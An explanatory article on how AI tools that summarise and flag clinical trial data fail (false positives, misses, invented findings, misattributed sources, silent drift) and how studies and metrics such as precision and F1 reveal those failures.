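# How AI systems that summarise and flag clinical trial data fail, and how the failures are found

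## What AI does in trial oversight, and five ways it can go wrong

A clinical trial gives an experimental treatment to volunteers and records what happens to them, partly to learn whether the treatment works and partly to notice harm in time to act. This quickly produces a large volume of clinic notes, laboratory results, scan reports, forms and letters from other hospitals. Drug companies, hospitals and regulators have begun to use AI to process these records. Some systems summarise a long record in a few paragraphs for a physician. Others flag records, marking them as needing human attention. Much of the recent work uses large language models, which learn from text and produce their output one word or part of a word at a time.

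These systems can go wrong in five ways. They can flag a problem that is not there (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). They can state a finding that the records neither contain nor imply (a hallucinated finding), or link a statement to a record, visit, person or document that does not support it (a source-attribution error). A system that once worked can also get worse without producing an error message (silent drift). These five types overlap more than their names suggest, and classifying a real mistake correctly takes some knowledge of who uses trial data and how the data reach them.

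### Who oversees a trial

Good Clinical Practice, an international standard, divides responsibility for a trial between the sponsor and the investigators. Its current text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The sponsor, usually a drug company, is responsible for the trial as a whole. An investigator, usually a physician, runs the trial at one hospital or clinic (a site) and is responsible for the participants there. Investigators need quick access to all the information about an individual participant, including results from outside the site, such as those from a central laboratory.

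The sponsor's monitors check the sites' work. They compare the data that a site has reported with the source records, the original documents or entries in which somebody first recorded the facts, and look for missing values, odd values and harms that the site reported late. They need the originals because a summary is of little use for checking whether the summaries are right.

The medical monitor has a similar title but a different job. Medical monitors are the sponsor's physicians, who review safety data while the trial runs and rarely meet participants. They need to notice when the same problem appears at two distant sites, then trace the pattern back to the individual notes.

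A sponsor may also appoint an independent data monitoring committee to review the accumulated safety and efficacy data periodically and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members work largely from tables and counts, so an error in one participant's record reaches them as a slightly wrong number that doesn't look unusual. The ethics committee protects participants' rights and welfare. At least one of its five or more members should come from outside the medical sciences, so it needs new safety information in a form that a layperson can assess. Regulators need to be told quickly about serious and unexpected reactions, and later they need records complete enough for an inspector to reconstruct what happened.

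### One adverse event, from the clinic to the regulator

Take a fictional participant, number 1042, in a trial of a checkpoint inhibitor. This kind of cancer drug releases a brake on the immune system, which may then attack healthy organs as well as the tumour. Physicians call such harm an immune-related adverse event. It can take the form of hepatitis in the liver, pneumonitis in the lungs or colitis in the bowel. The file on participant 1042 holds the following:

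- Week 6: the liver enzyme ALT is normal.
- Week 9: ALT is 190 U/L, against an upper limit of 40.
- Week 12, clinic note: "pneumonitis considered, CT clear".
- Family history: a brother has colitis.
- There is no biopsy report.

ALT leaks into the blood from injured liver cells, and 190 is nearly five times the upper limit. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the treatment caused it, and a laboratory value like this can be one. The value first appears in a laboratory report. The investigator reviews it and writes a note, and both documents are source records. Site staff then enter the data the protocol asks for into the case report form, which carries them to the sponsor. AI is already used at this step. *Making AI Safety Routine* (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026) lists data capture, eligibility screening and image interpretation among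 its uses at trial sites.

The next step is coding. Investigators describe the same thing in different words, so coders give each event a standard term, usually from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. The sponsor can then count "raised ALT" and "liver enzymes up" under one heading. Language models can extract case details from free text for this kind of processing. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), written by an international group on drug safety, includes such extraction among its use cases, along with causality assessment, support for detecting new safety signals, and summaries of large stores of safety documents.

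Safety reviewers ask, among other things, whether an event is serious and whether the drug caused it. The European Medicines Agency text defines "serious" as death, a threat to life, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, or an important medical event that may need treatment to prevent one of these. An ALT of 190 alone meets none of the first five criteria. But if participant 1042 goes into hospital because of it, the investigator should tell the sponsor immediately and give an opinion on the cause. The sponsor sends the regulator an expedited report if the drug may reasonably have caused the event and its nature or severity does not match the reactions already expected from the drug. These decisions depend on what the participant had and when it began, so an AI summary that gets either wrong can delay a report the regulator needed or trigger an unnecessary one.

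The regulator may also be using AI. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant that runs on a large language model (Axios, *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, 2025). According to the FDA, Elsa can summarise adverse events to support safety assessments, and staff were already using it to speed up protocol reviews and choose priority targets for inspection. One AI summary can now be based on another, two steps removed from the source record.

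Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, an account of an expert meeting in January 2026, puts summarising in the low-risk class, where light checks are enough. It puts decisions about a trial's endpoints, the outcomes used to judge the drug, in the high-risk class. Light checks seem reasonable for a summary of meeting minutes. They are harder to accept for a safety summary that a medical monitor reads in place of the record, because an omission there directly affects a medical decision. However, the experts at the meeting concluded that human review of every AI output is not feasible at scale.

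### Tools that compare sites and tools that read notes

Sponsors were using software to look for problems in trial data well before language models arrived. In centralised monitoring, sponsor staff evaluate data from many sites without visiting them. The scoping review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* traces the early versions to key risk indicators, which are single measures with an acceptable range, such as the rate at which a site carries out the required procedures. Fuller statistical monitoring checks for more kinds of problem. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to search for digit preference (a site that favours certain final digits), suspicious rounding, visits dated on weekends or holidays, and values too close to the average or too far from it. They wanted to find both honest errors and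 fraud.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, describe how a commercial version works. For each variable the software runs between one and eight tests that compare a site with all the sites in the trial. A site whose patients have an average temperature of 35.5 °C, against 36.9 °C for the study as a whole, would stand out. The statistical models allow for ordinary variation between sites. The software then combines the P-values, typically at least 500 per site, into one overall P-value and takes minus its base-10 logarithm as the site's score. A score of 1.3 corresponds to P = 0.05, and the software flags sites from there upwards. It makes no correction for multiple testing, so it may flag more than 5% of sites even when none is truly unusual. de Viron and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since they would rather inspect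 too many sites than too few.

They also looked at 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. By the time the study teams had closed their investigations, the score had improved at 83% of the sites, compared with 56% in two older trials that ran without such monitoring. Most of the researchers work for the software's vendor. An extreme score tends to move back towards the average on its own, which may partly explain the 56%. The analysis covered only flags that the study teams had chosen to investigate, so it cannot show what share of all flags were false alarms.

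Software of this kind does not process free text, so it would miss the words "CT clear". Participant 1042's ALT is one number among the hundreds from that site and would barely move the site's average. A language model processes the notes of one participant at a time, and can recognise that a paragraph about fatigue and dark urine may concern the liver even if nobody wrote "hepatitis". But its output also contains more that can be wrong, because a single line can include a diagnosis, a date and a citation, while a statistical flag indicates only that a site looks odd.

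A plain rule may suit some problems better than either tool. A rule that flags any ALT above three times the upper limit of normal would catch the 190 every time, provided the value is in the right field and unit.

### Scoring the flags

To score a flagging system, researchers need a reference standard, the expert judgement against which they compare its outputs. Experts make mistakes too, and an apparent false positive is occasionally an event that they overlooked. Suppose that experts go through 1,000 participants' records and find an immune-related adverse event in 50 of them, and that a system flags 135:

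| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real problems that the system flags, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of problem-free records that it leaves alone, which is 855 out of 950, or 90%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. It is only 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so a medical monitor who works through the flags will find no real problem in about seven out of ten.

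F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

In the example, F1 is 0.43. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The calculation leaves out the 855 records that the system correctly ignored.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common the problem is. If 200 of the 1,000 participants have an event, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system makes 240 flags, of which 160 are correct. Precision rises to 67% and F1 to 0.73. Precision and F1 measured in a hospital cohort with many events may therefore overstate how well the system will perform in a trial with few.

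Real results can be lopsided in the same way. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reviews irAE-GPT, which used GPT-4o (since superseded by OpenAI) to find immune-related adverse events in three patient cohorts. Sensitivity ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.94, but F1 was only 0.56 to 0.66 because the system tended to report too many events. The cohorts were retrospective, and Zitu and colleagues knew of no tool for immune-related events whose performance had been demonstrated in a prospective trial.

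An F1 score combines misses and false positives into one number. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (2026), reviewers looking for skin reactions in clinical notes reached an F1 of 0.88 with a language model's help and 0.77 without it. Either fewer misses or fewer false positives could produce that gain, and the difference matters to a safety physician. The score also depends on whether it counts participants or events. If a system flags participant 1042 for pneumonitis, but the event the experts listed was the ALT rise, a score that counts participants will record a success even though the system flagged the wrong event.

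### Five outputs on participant 1042

| Failure | The system's output | What the file holds |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Pneumonitis flagged as an event, week 12 | The physician considered pneumonitis; the CT was clear |
| False negative | No flag, and no mention of ALT in the summary | ALT of 190 U/L at week 9 |
| Hallucinated finding | "Biopsy-confirmed hepatitis" | A raised ALT and no biopsy |
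| Source-attribution error | "ALT 190 U/L", with a link to the week-6 report | 190 U/L at week 9; a normal value at week 6 |
| Silent drift | No flag for the ALT rise after a software update | The same ALT of 190 U/L, which the earlier version flagged |

The labels depend on different comparisons. A reviewer finds false positives and false negatives by comparing the output with the best available judgement of what happened to the participant, and finds hallucinated findings and source-attribution errors by checking the output against the documents. Reviewers can detect drift only by comparing the system's performance with its own earlier performance. One mistake can therefore fit several labels, or not fit one that a reader might expect.

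The invented biopsy is a case of the latter. Participant 1042 does have a liver problem, and immune-related hepatitis is a reasonable suspicion. If the reference standard lists a liver event, the flag counts as one of the 40 correct ones, and the invented biopsy does not affect sensitivity, specificity, precision or F1. It could still do harm, because a tissue diagnosis would make the suspicion look confirmed, and a physician might stop a useful cancer drug as a result.

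The number with the week-6 link is correct. But suppose the participant began taking a second medicine in week 7. A reader who relies on the link's date will conclude that the liver trouble came first and rule out the second medicine as a cause.

The pneumonitis flag is easier to correct, since anyone who opens the week-12 note will see that the scan was clear. It would be worse if the system wrote "pneumonitis diagnosed at week 12" in a summary. That would be a hallucinated finding as well as a false positive, because no record contains that diagnosis.

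A reviewer who sees only the updated version's output sees an ordinary false negative. The reviewer needs the earlier result to know that something changed. Even then, one comparison is weak evidence, because a language model may give different outputs for the same input. A tester would want to run both versions several times, on more records than this one.

### The brother's colitis

Suppose the system reports colitis in participant 1042, who doesn't have it but whose brother does. If the report raises a flag, the flag is a false positive. The output is also a source-attribution error, because it assigns the brother's condition to the participant. Whether it is a hallucinated finding as well is debatable, since no record lists colitis as this participant's condition. The most workable test is whether the records mention the finding in anyone at all. By that test, the colitis is a misattribution,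 because the records mention it in the brother, and the biopsy is a hallucination, because they mention no biopsy for anyone.

The label matters because each type of error needs a different repair. One natural defence against hallucinated findings is to make the system quote a passage that mentions the finding. Here it would quote the line about the brother, which contains the word "colitis", and the error would pass the check. A developer who saw only a false positive might make the system less likely to flag colitis. The system would then miss more real cases of a known harm of this class of drug, and it would still confuse relatives with participants. A suitable repair is to have the system record whose condition each finding is, keep family history separate from the participant's own history, and check that the passage refers to the right person as well as the right condition.

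A flag can also be correct when its attribution is wrong. If participant 1042 later develops colitis, for example, the system may correctly flag it but cite the line about the brother as evidence. A reviewer who follows the link will find a relative's illness and may dismiss a real event.

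## False positives: flags on problems that are not there

Most of a system's flags can be wrong even when it judges nearly every record correctly. This happens when the problem it looks for is rare, as serious harms in a trial usually are.

Suppose a system checks 10,000 hospital encounters for immune-related hepatitis, which is present in 1.1% of them. Its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 94%. It flags about 105 of the 110 encounters with hepatitis. It also flags 6% of the 9,890 without it, which adds 593. A physician who works through all 698 flags will find that 15% are right. In general:

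precision = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

With the problem present in 1.1% of records and specificity at 94%, better sensitivity would hardly help, since only 16% of the flags would be right even if the system missed nothing. Specificity would have to rise to about 98.9% before half the flags were right.

### The study behind the 15%

The example is close to a real result. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a sensitivity of about 95%, a specificity of about 94% and a precision of about 15%. Its table of studies gives the source of these figures as *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events* (Sun and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers had individually checked 7,555 hospital admissions of patients on checkpoint inhibitors,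 and attributed 2.0% of them to colitis caused by the drug, 1.1% to hepatitis, 0.8% to myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and 0.7% to pneumonitis. The model was Mistral OpenOrca, a small open model that is now well out of date.

The 15% is a result on old records, so it doesn't show what would happen in a live service. The admissions ran from 2011 to 2023, and the abstract presents the method as a tool for large retrospective studies, although the pharmacy review calls the comparison prospective.

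Rarity lowers the precision of other methods as well. *Detection of immune-related adverse events among hospitalized patients using large language models*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group (Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues), compared the model with hospital diagnosis codes in 5,677 patients, 47 of whom had pneumonitis. Based on the sensitivities and specificities in the abstract, the codes would have produced about 35 correct flags and 630 false ones, a precision of 5%. The model would have produced 46 correct flags and about 300 false ones, a precision of 13%.

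Some of the flags counted as false may have been correct. Kerry Reynolds, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that the model had found immune-related events that the manual review missed.

One remedy is to pass the model only records that a simpler filter has already picked out, so that a larger share of them contain a real problem. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) studied 309 cancer patients who already had a diagnosis code for the disease. Two lung specialists decided who really had it. Across 36 combinations of model and input, the language models' precision was 14.3 percentage points higher than that of the best published rule that did not depend on specialists' coding. The filter must miss few real cases, because the model cannot find those it never receives.

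### Real events that the drug did not cause

Rarity explains why a small error rate does so much damage. The best evidence on why the errors occur is the full report on irAE-GPT, whose F1 scores appeared in the previous section. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, on the records of 442 patients who had received checkpoint inhibitors. Vanderbilt University Medical Center provided 100 of the patients, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) provided 70, and seven trials sponsored by Roche provided 272. The prompt gave the model one document and a list of events. For each event, the model had to answer yes or no to whether the patient had experienced it because of a checkpoint inhibitor.

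On the trial data, sensitivity was 0.92, specificity 0.96 and precision 0.41. Precision at the two hospitals was 0.42 and 0.41. These figures are for named events such as colitis. The F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.66 quoted earlier are for whole organ systems, which is an easier test because any lung event counts as "pulmonary". Vanderbilt Health's *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026) gives 0.8 as the level at which a model might qualify to drive automated clinical decision support, and even the organ-system scores are well below that.

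The team then reviewed 261 notes that had produced false positives. In 186 of them (71.3%), the note recorded the event but gave either no cause or an unrelated one. A patient on a checkpoint inhibitor can also catch an ordinary bowel infection, and the clinician may not record whether the drug or the infection caused the colitis. The prompt probably made this worse, because it allowed only yes or no answers, so the model could not report "colitis, cause unclear".

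The scores for single notes fit this explanation. The team ran GPT-4o on 667 notes from 20 Vanderbilt patients, with these results for five of the 17 events:

| Event | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Myasthenia gravis (a muscle-weakness disorder) | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Colitis | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.989 |
| Pneumonitis | 0.316 | 0.750 | 0.980 |
| Fever | 0.080 | 0.667 | 0.965 |
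| Joint pain | 0.045 | 1.000 | 0.904 |

Cancer patients get fevers and sore joints for many reasons, and more than nine in ten flags for those symptoms were wrong. Myasthenia gravis, by contrast, has a specific name and few other conditions could be mistaken for it. With only 20 patients, though, one or two people may account for most of the notes on any one event. Rarity also lowers precision. Specificity is nearly the same for colitis and pneumonitis, but pneumonitis appeared in fewer notes, so its precision is less than half that of colitis.

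Whether these flags count as errors depends on what the sponsor wants them for. If a gallstone had caused participant 1042's raised ALT, a flag for "immune-related hepatitis" would be false, but a flag for "raised ALT, cause not established" would be correct and useful, because the raised ALT would still be an adverse event. Many of the 186 flags might have been acceptable with the second kind of label, leaving the investigator to determine the cause. They would still do harm if somebody added them directly to a count of immune-related events.

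### Possible, hypothetical and overlooked events

Another 44 of the notes (16.9%) mentioned the event only as a possibility or hypothetical risk, or in someone other than the patient. Oncology notes contain a lot of this language. A physician who starts a patient on a checkpoint inhibitor usually warns about colitis, hepatitis and pneumonitis, and records the warning in the note. The week-12 entry for participant 1042, "pneumonitis considered, CT clear", is harder because it raises a diagnosis and then rules it out without using the word "no".

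Simple keyword searches wrongly flag plain denials such as "no evidence of colitis". Bejan and colleagues don't list denials among the main sources of error, which may mean that the GPT models handled them fairly well. A developer who tests only for negation may therefore be testing only the easier part of the problem.

In 22 of the notes (8.4%), the flag was right and the expert annotators had overlooked a real event. One note included the phrase "treated with ipilimumab c/b hypophysitis and colitis". Ipilimumab is a checkpoint inhibitor, "c/b" stands for "complicated by", and hypophysitis is inflammation of the pituitary gland. A tired reader could easily miss that. Such oversights make a system look slightly worse than it is. If 8.4% of the false positives in the trial data were also real events, precision would rise from 0.41 to about 0.46.

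### Trial patients chosen because something had happened

The Roche figures are the most relevant ones for a sponsor, and they need the most careful interpretation. From the 3,471 patients on checkpoint inhibitors in the seven trials, the team drew 272 whose coded data contained MedDRA terms that might indicate an immune-related event. All 272 had at least one event in the reference standard, although Bejan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the terms, such as influenza, may not be immune-related events. The model also had easier text to read than clinic notes. The sponsor's physicians and scientists had written a single narrative for each patient from the case report forms.

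Precision was only 0.41 even though every patient in the group had an event. The score pools yes-or-no questions, one for each patient and each event, and a patient with colitis still has "no" as the right answer for nearly every other event on the list. Together, the sensitivity, specificity and precision imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 3% of the questions.

That share would be even lower in a whole trial population. If it fell to 1% and the system kept its sensitivity and specificity, precision would drop to about 19%. Specificity might improve, since the records of patients who have had no such event probably contain fewer confusing passages. The study included no event-free trial patients, so it could not test this.

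Patient selection also distorts comparisons between systems. Bejan and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.73 for colitis, hepatitis, pneumonitis and, where it occurred, myocarditis. They compare these with the 0.26 that Mistral OpenOrca, an older model, would have scored in the study by Sun and colleagues, and conclude that it underperformed, though they describe the comparison as indirect. But the UCSF patients had all been hospitalised with an immune-related event, and 23 of the 70 (33%) had colitis, compared with 2.0% of admissions in Sun and colleagues' study. If Mistral OpenOrca kept its average sensitivity and specificity at the UCSF rate of colitis, its F1 would be about 0.91. It probably wouldn't keep them in such a sick group, but the difference in rates is large enough to account for the whole gap, so the F1 scores are not good evidence that either model is better.

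### Many notes, many chances to be wrong

Each extra note gives a system another chance to raise a false flag. In the test on single notes, GPT-4o left 98.9% of the colitis-free notes unflagged. The 100 Vanderbilt patients in the main analysis had an average of 264 notes each. If errors were independent, a colitis-free patient with 264 notes would have about a 5% chance (0.989^264) of getting no flags, so about 95% of such patients would be flagged at least once. With seven notes per patient, the UCSF average, about 7% would be flagged.

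In practice, errors cluster in some patients' records. Clinicians copy paragraphs from one note into the next, so a single ambiguous sentence may appear dozens of times. The team had also set the models to choose the most probable answer every time, so the same sentence is likely to produce the same mistake. A patient with a long-standing bowel disease might get a false flag in every second note, and another patient none in 300. This clustering brings the share of patients with at least one false flag below the 95% expected if errors were independent, perhaps far below. It also makes the remaining false positives more convincing, because many notes appear to support each one.

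Data from trial patients provide some direct evidence that false positives accumulate across a patient's notes. Bakouny, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a large language model (LLM) for pan-cancer automated detection*, tested the open model Llama 3.1 on 1,754 patients from 675 trials. According to the table in Zitu and colleagues' pharmacy review, specificity fell from 99.0% on single notes to 80.4% on whole patients for colitis, and from 97.7% to 70.1% for pneumonitis. If errors on different notes were independent, about 22 notes per patient would be enough to produce the drop for colitis. The single-note figures come from a sample of only 100, so the 99.0% could easily be a point or two out. The whole-patient results were judged against the adverse-event data that the trials had collected, so some of the apparent false positives may be events that site staff never reported.

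For the Vanderbilt patients, Bejan and colleagues responded by requiring more than one positive note. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best F1 for each model: 6 notes for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-4o. They required only one positive document at UCSF and in the Roche trials.

The thresholds helped, but precision across all events was still only 0.42. If errors were independent, a patient without colitis would have about three notes wrongly flagged on average and would almost never reach the threshold of 18. One likely reason for the low precision is that errors cluster in the same patients. Another is that vague symptoms produce more false flags. At the specificity for joint pain, 0.904, a patient with 264 notes would have about 25 wrongly flagged. The team also chose the thresholds on the same 100 patients it used for scoring, which inflates the measured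 performance. Even so, sensitivity at those thresholds was only 0.57.

A different approach is to ask the model more than once about the same note. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran the detection step three times on each note and used a further model call to settle any disagreement. On 263 retrospective notes from a Boston health system, with GPT-4.1-mini, this raised F1 to 0.92, from 0.78 with a single run. Repetition removes mistakes that vary from run to run but can't do much about a sentence that the model misreads every time. The F1 scores also don't show how much of the gain came from fewer false positives.

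### Many tests on one site

Statistical monitoring of sites has the same problem, but with tests instead of notes. At the usual 5% threshold, a site with nothing wrong has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. About 25 of the 500 P-values per site in the commercial software described in the previous section would fall below 0.05 by chance. The software combines them into a single score, so the sponsor does not get 25 separate alarms for each site, but in a trial with 200 sites and nothing wrong at any of them, it would still flag about ten.

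Few published figures show how often such flags are right. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a scoping review, found only eight reports with any usable accuracy statistics. Specificity reached 90% in four of the seven reports where the reviewers could obtain it, and sensitivity reached 90% in one of seven. These counts are generous, because a report needed to reach 90% in only one scenario. If one site in 20 had a real problem, about two-thirds of the flags would be false even for a method with 90% on both measures.

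The most concrete result comes from a large international trial, described in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015). A senior monitor visited 12 sites that the statistics had flagged and nine low-scoring sites that local teams suspected of having problems. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and at two of the other nine, so the statistics had a precision of 92% and did better than local suspicion. However, the problems at ten of the flagged sites were minor, and the researchers call this kind of problem "sloppy practice". A sponsor worried about fraud or danger to participants would count most of the visits to flagged sites as false alarms. The sample was also very small.

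False flags are hard to identify partly because nobody knows for certain which sites are sound. Kirkwood and Hackshaw tried their programs on three trials, and in one of them they planted data errors and fake patients. This lets a tester tell which flags are right, although invented fraud may be easier to spot than real fraud.

### What false flags cost

False flags most obviously waste reviewers' time. Sun and colleagues estimate that reviewing one patient's chart by hand takes 15 minutes. At that rate, the 593 false flags in the hepatitis example would take 148 hours to review. But a physician would need 2,500 hours to review all 10,000 charts without the system, and only about 175 to check every flag, true or false, with it. A precision of 15% is therefore quite tolerable in a tool that only sorts charts for a human reader. Gallifant and colleagues measured a median of 428 seconds per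 note for clinical research staff working without AI. Those staff were labelling six kinds of event in detail, so dismissing one false flag should be quicker.

In a trial, a false flag also makes work for other people. A monitor who can't resolve a flag centrally sends the site a query, and a coordinator there has to find the source record, perhaps ask the investigator, and write a reply. A statistical flag may lead to a visit, and *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* notes that monitoring already takes up a large proportion of a trial's operating costs. None of the studies discussed here gives the cost of a wasted query. Physicians who repeatedly open flagged charts and find no problem may also start to skim them.

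False flags can also make a dangerous drug look safer than it is if somebody counts them without checking. Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, and that 4% of the first group and 1% of the second develop hepatitis. A system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94% would flag about 96 participants in the drug group and 69 in the placebo group, because it adds nearly 60 false positives to each. The risk on the drug would then appear to be only 1.4 times as high as on the placebo, when it is really four times as high. Larghero and colleagues projected the same kind of dilution for drug-induced lung disease.

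## False negatives: problems the system misses or leaves out

A reviewer can dismiss a false flag by opening the record, but when the system misses an event, nobody has a reason to open it. Participant 1042's ALT of 190 U/L at week 9 could go unnoticed in three ways. The system might never flag it. It might flag it as a mild abnormality, which would put it at the bottom of the medical monitor's list. Or it might leave the ALT out of a summary in which every sentence is true, such as "pneumonitis considered, CT clear, treatment continues".

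The last kind, an omission, needs a narrow definition because every summary leaves out most of the record. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts information as omitted only if it was clinically important, appeared in the reference text and was needed for safe care. By that test, the missing ALT is an omission in a summary for the medical monitor but might not be in one for the ethics committee.

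### Events graded too low

Cancer trials usually grade the severity of an event with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), whose grades run from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). An ALT between three and five times the upper limit is grade 2, and one above five times is grade 3. The ALT of 190 is therefore grade 2. If a repeat test at week 10 gave 240, the event would become grade 3, and a system that relied on the week-9 report would grade it too low. Clinicians use the grade to decide whether to pause the drug, reduce the dose or monitor more closely.

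Detection scores usually don't count an event as missed if the system flags it but grades it too low. Suppose 20 participants have an event of grade 3 or above, and the system flags 18 of them but assigns grade 2 to six of the 18. Its sensitivity for severe events appears to be 90%. If the medical monitor receives alerts only for grade 3 and above, the alerts cover only 12 of the 20 participants, or 60%.

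The pharmacy review by Zitu and colleagues found that AI systems graded side effects less reliably than they detected them. One GPT-4 system assigned chemotherapy side effects to the right general class 82–86% of the time but did worse on exact grades. In radiotherapy records, another model's F1 for grading inflammation of the oesophagus was 0.92 on single notes but 0.73 on whole patients. The review doesn't separate grades that were too low from grades that were too high, and other studies give examples of both. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) includes a physician's comment that a cardiology note recorded "severe" narrowing of the aortic valve while the AI summary had "moderate", though the paper's discussion seems to describe the swap the other way round. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted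 Generation*, a study of hospital records on acute poisoning, lists a severity score that was consistently one point too high among the typical errors of the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

Clinical notes often don't record how severe an adverse event was, which leaves a model no grade to copy. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, used an early version of GPT-4 on the notes of 293 patients who had received CAR-T therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. Accuracy was 0.97 for the grade of cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous immune overreaction, and 0.91 for the grade of a related nerve toxicity. However, grades were undocumented for 62.3% of cytokine release syndrome cases and 56.1% of nerve toxicity cases. The accuracy test, on 50 notes, measured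 whether the model could copy a grade that a clinician had written down. It didn't show whether the model could work one out from a temperature and a blood pressure, which a medical monitor would often need.

### Why systems miss events

A system may miss an event when clinicians don't use its usual name. irAE-GPT, for example, missed synonyms such as "liver inflammation". Zitu and colleagues also warn that a model trained on one hospital's abbreviations and templates may do worse at others. In one study they reviewed, 100 annotated notes raised F1 by 40% compared with giving the model no examples.

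The evidence for a problem may also be spread across several documents. Participant 1042's laboratory report contains the ALT result, but a nurse's note might mention dark urine and a letter from another hospital might list a new medicine. None of these documents alone is strong evidence of liver injury caused by a drug. A system that processes one document at a time, as irAE-GPT did, never analyses the three together, and if it flags no possible injury in any of them, pooling its answers afterwards won't reveal one.

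Some text never reaches the model. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including its own output, and one physician complained that this limited the summary to two notes. Guillot and colleagues began with 25,974 notes and kept 4,762, or 18%. They excluded nursing notes, imaging reports, consultations and discharge summaries, along with any note longer than 6,000 tokens or shorter than 71. The minimum would have excluded a one-line entry such as "ALT 190, recheck Friday". Newer models accept far more text, so the upper limit matters less now, but Kahl and colleagues caution that longer inputs can also introduce confusion.

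Retrieval can cause the same loss. A system that searches a large document store passes only the best-matching passages to the model, and a search for "hepatitis" may rank a line reading "ALT 190" below the cut-off. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. The tool ranks the sentences in a patient's record by how likely a clinician would be to use them in a summary, and keeps the top 100. On average, those 100 contained only 52% of the sentences labelled as relevant in the study. Better ranking alone could not have captured all the relevant sentences, because an average admission had about 220.

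Rare events cause problems in testing as well as in use. Sun and colleagues found myocarditis in 0.8% of admissions. At that rate, a test set of 600 admissions would contain about five cases. A system that finds all five has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but a system with a true sensitivity of only 55% would also find all five about one time in 20. A harm that nobody has yet seen with the drug won't be in the test set.

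A model told to be brief has to leave things out. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise notes with a median length of about 800 words. Its summaries had a median of 235 words, and 47% of them lacked something relevant. The older GPT-3.5 wrote longer summaries, of about 370 words, but 50% of them also lacked something relevant, so length can't be the whole explanation. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, accuracy rose with the length of the note (a correlation of 0.83), but the longer notes came largely from one of the two systems compared, so other differences between the systems could account for the result. What a summary should include also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that their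 tool omitted things partly because it used a single prompt for every specialty, although emergency and primary care physicians look for different facts.

### Where to set the threshold

Many systems give each record a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false flags. How low to set it depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false flag.

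In this example, where all the figures are invented, 50 of 1,000 participants have an event. Dismissing a false flag takes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, or $25. The table gives the total cost of misses and false flags at four thresholds, for an event that costs $500 if discovered late (such as a mild rash) and for one that costs $20,000 (such as hepatitis that leads to a hospital stay).

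| Threshold | Events found | Events missed | False flags | Total if a miss costs $500 | Total if a miss costs $20,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 19 | $10,475 | $400,475 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 95 | $7,375 | $202,375 |
| Loose | 45 | 5 | 285 | $9,625 | $107,125 |
| Very loose | 48 | 2 | 570 | $15,250 | $54,250 |

The medium threshold is best for the rash and the very loose one for the hepatitis. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer false flags per extra event found than the number considered as bad as one miss. Moving from loose to very loose finds three more events but adds 285 false flags, or 95 for each event. That is too many for the rash, where a miss is as bad as 20 false flags, but easily worthwhile for the hepatitis, where a miss is as bad as 800. A sponsor therefore has good reason to set different thresholds for different events.

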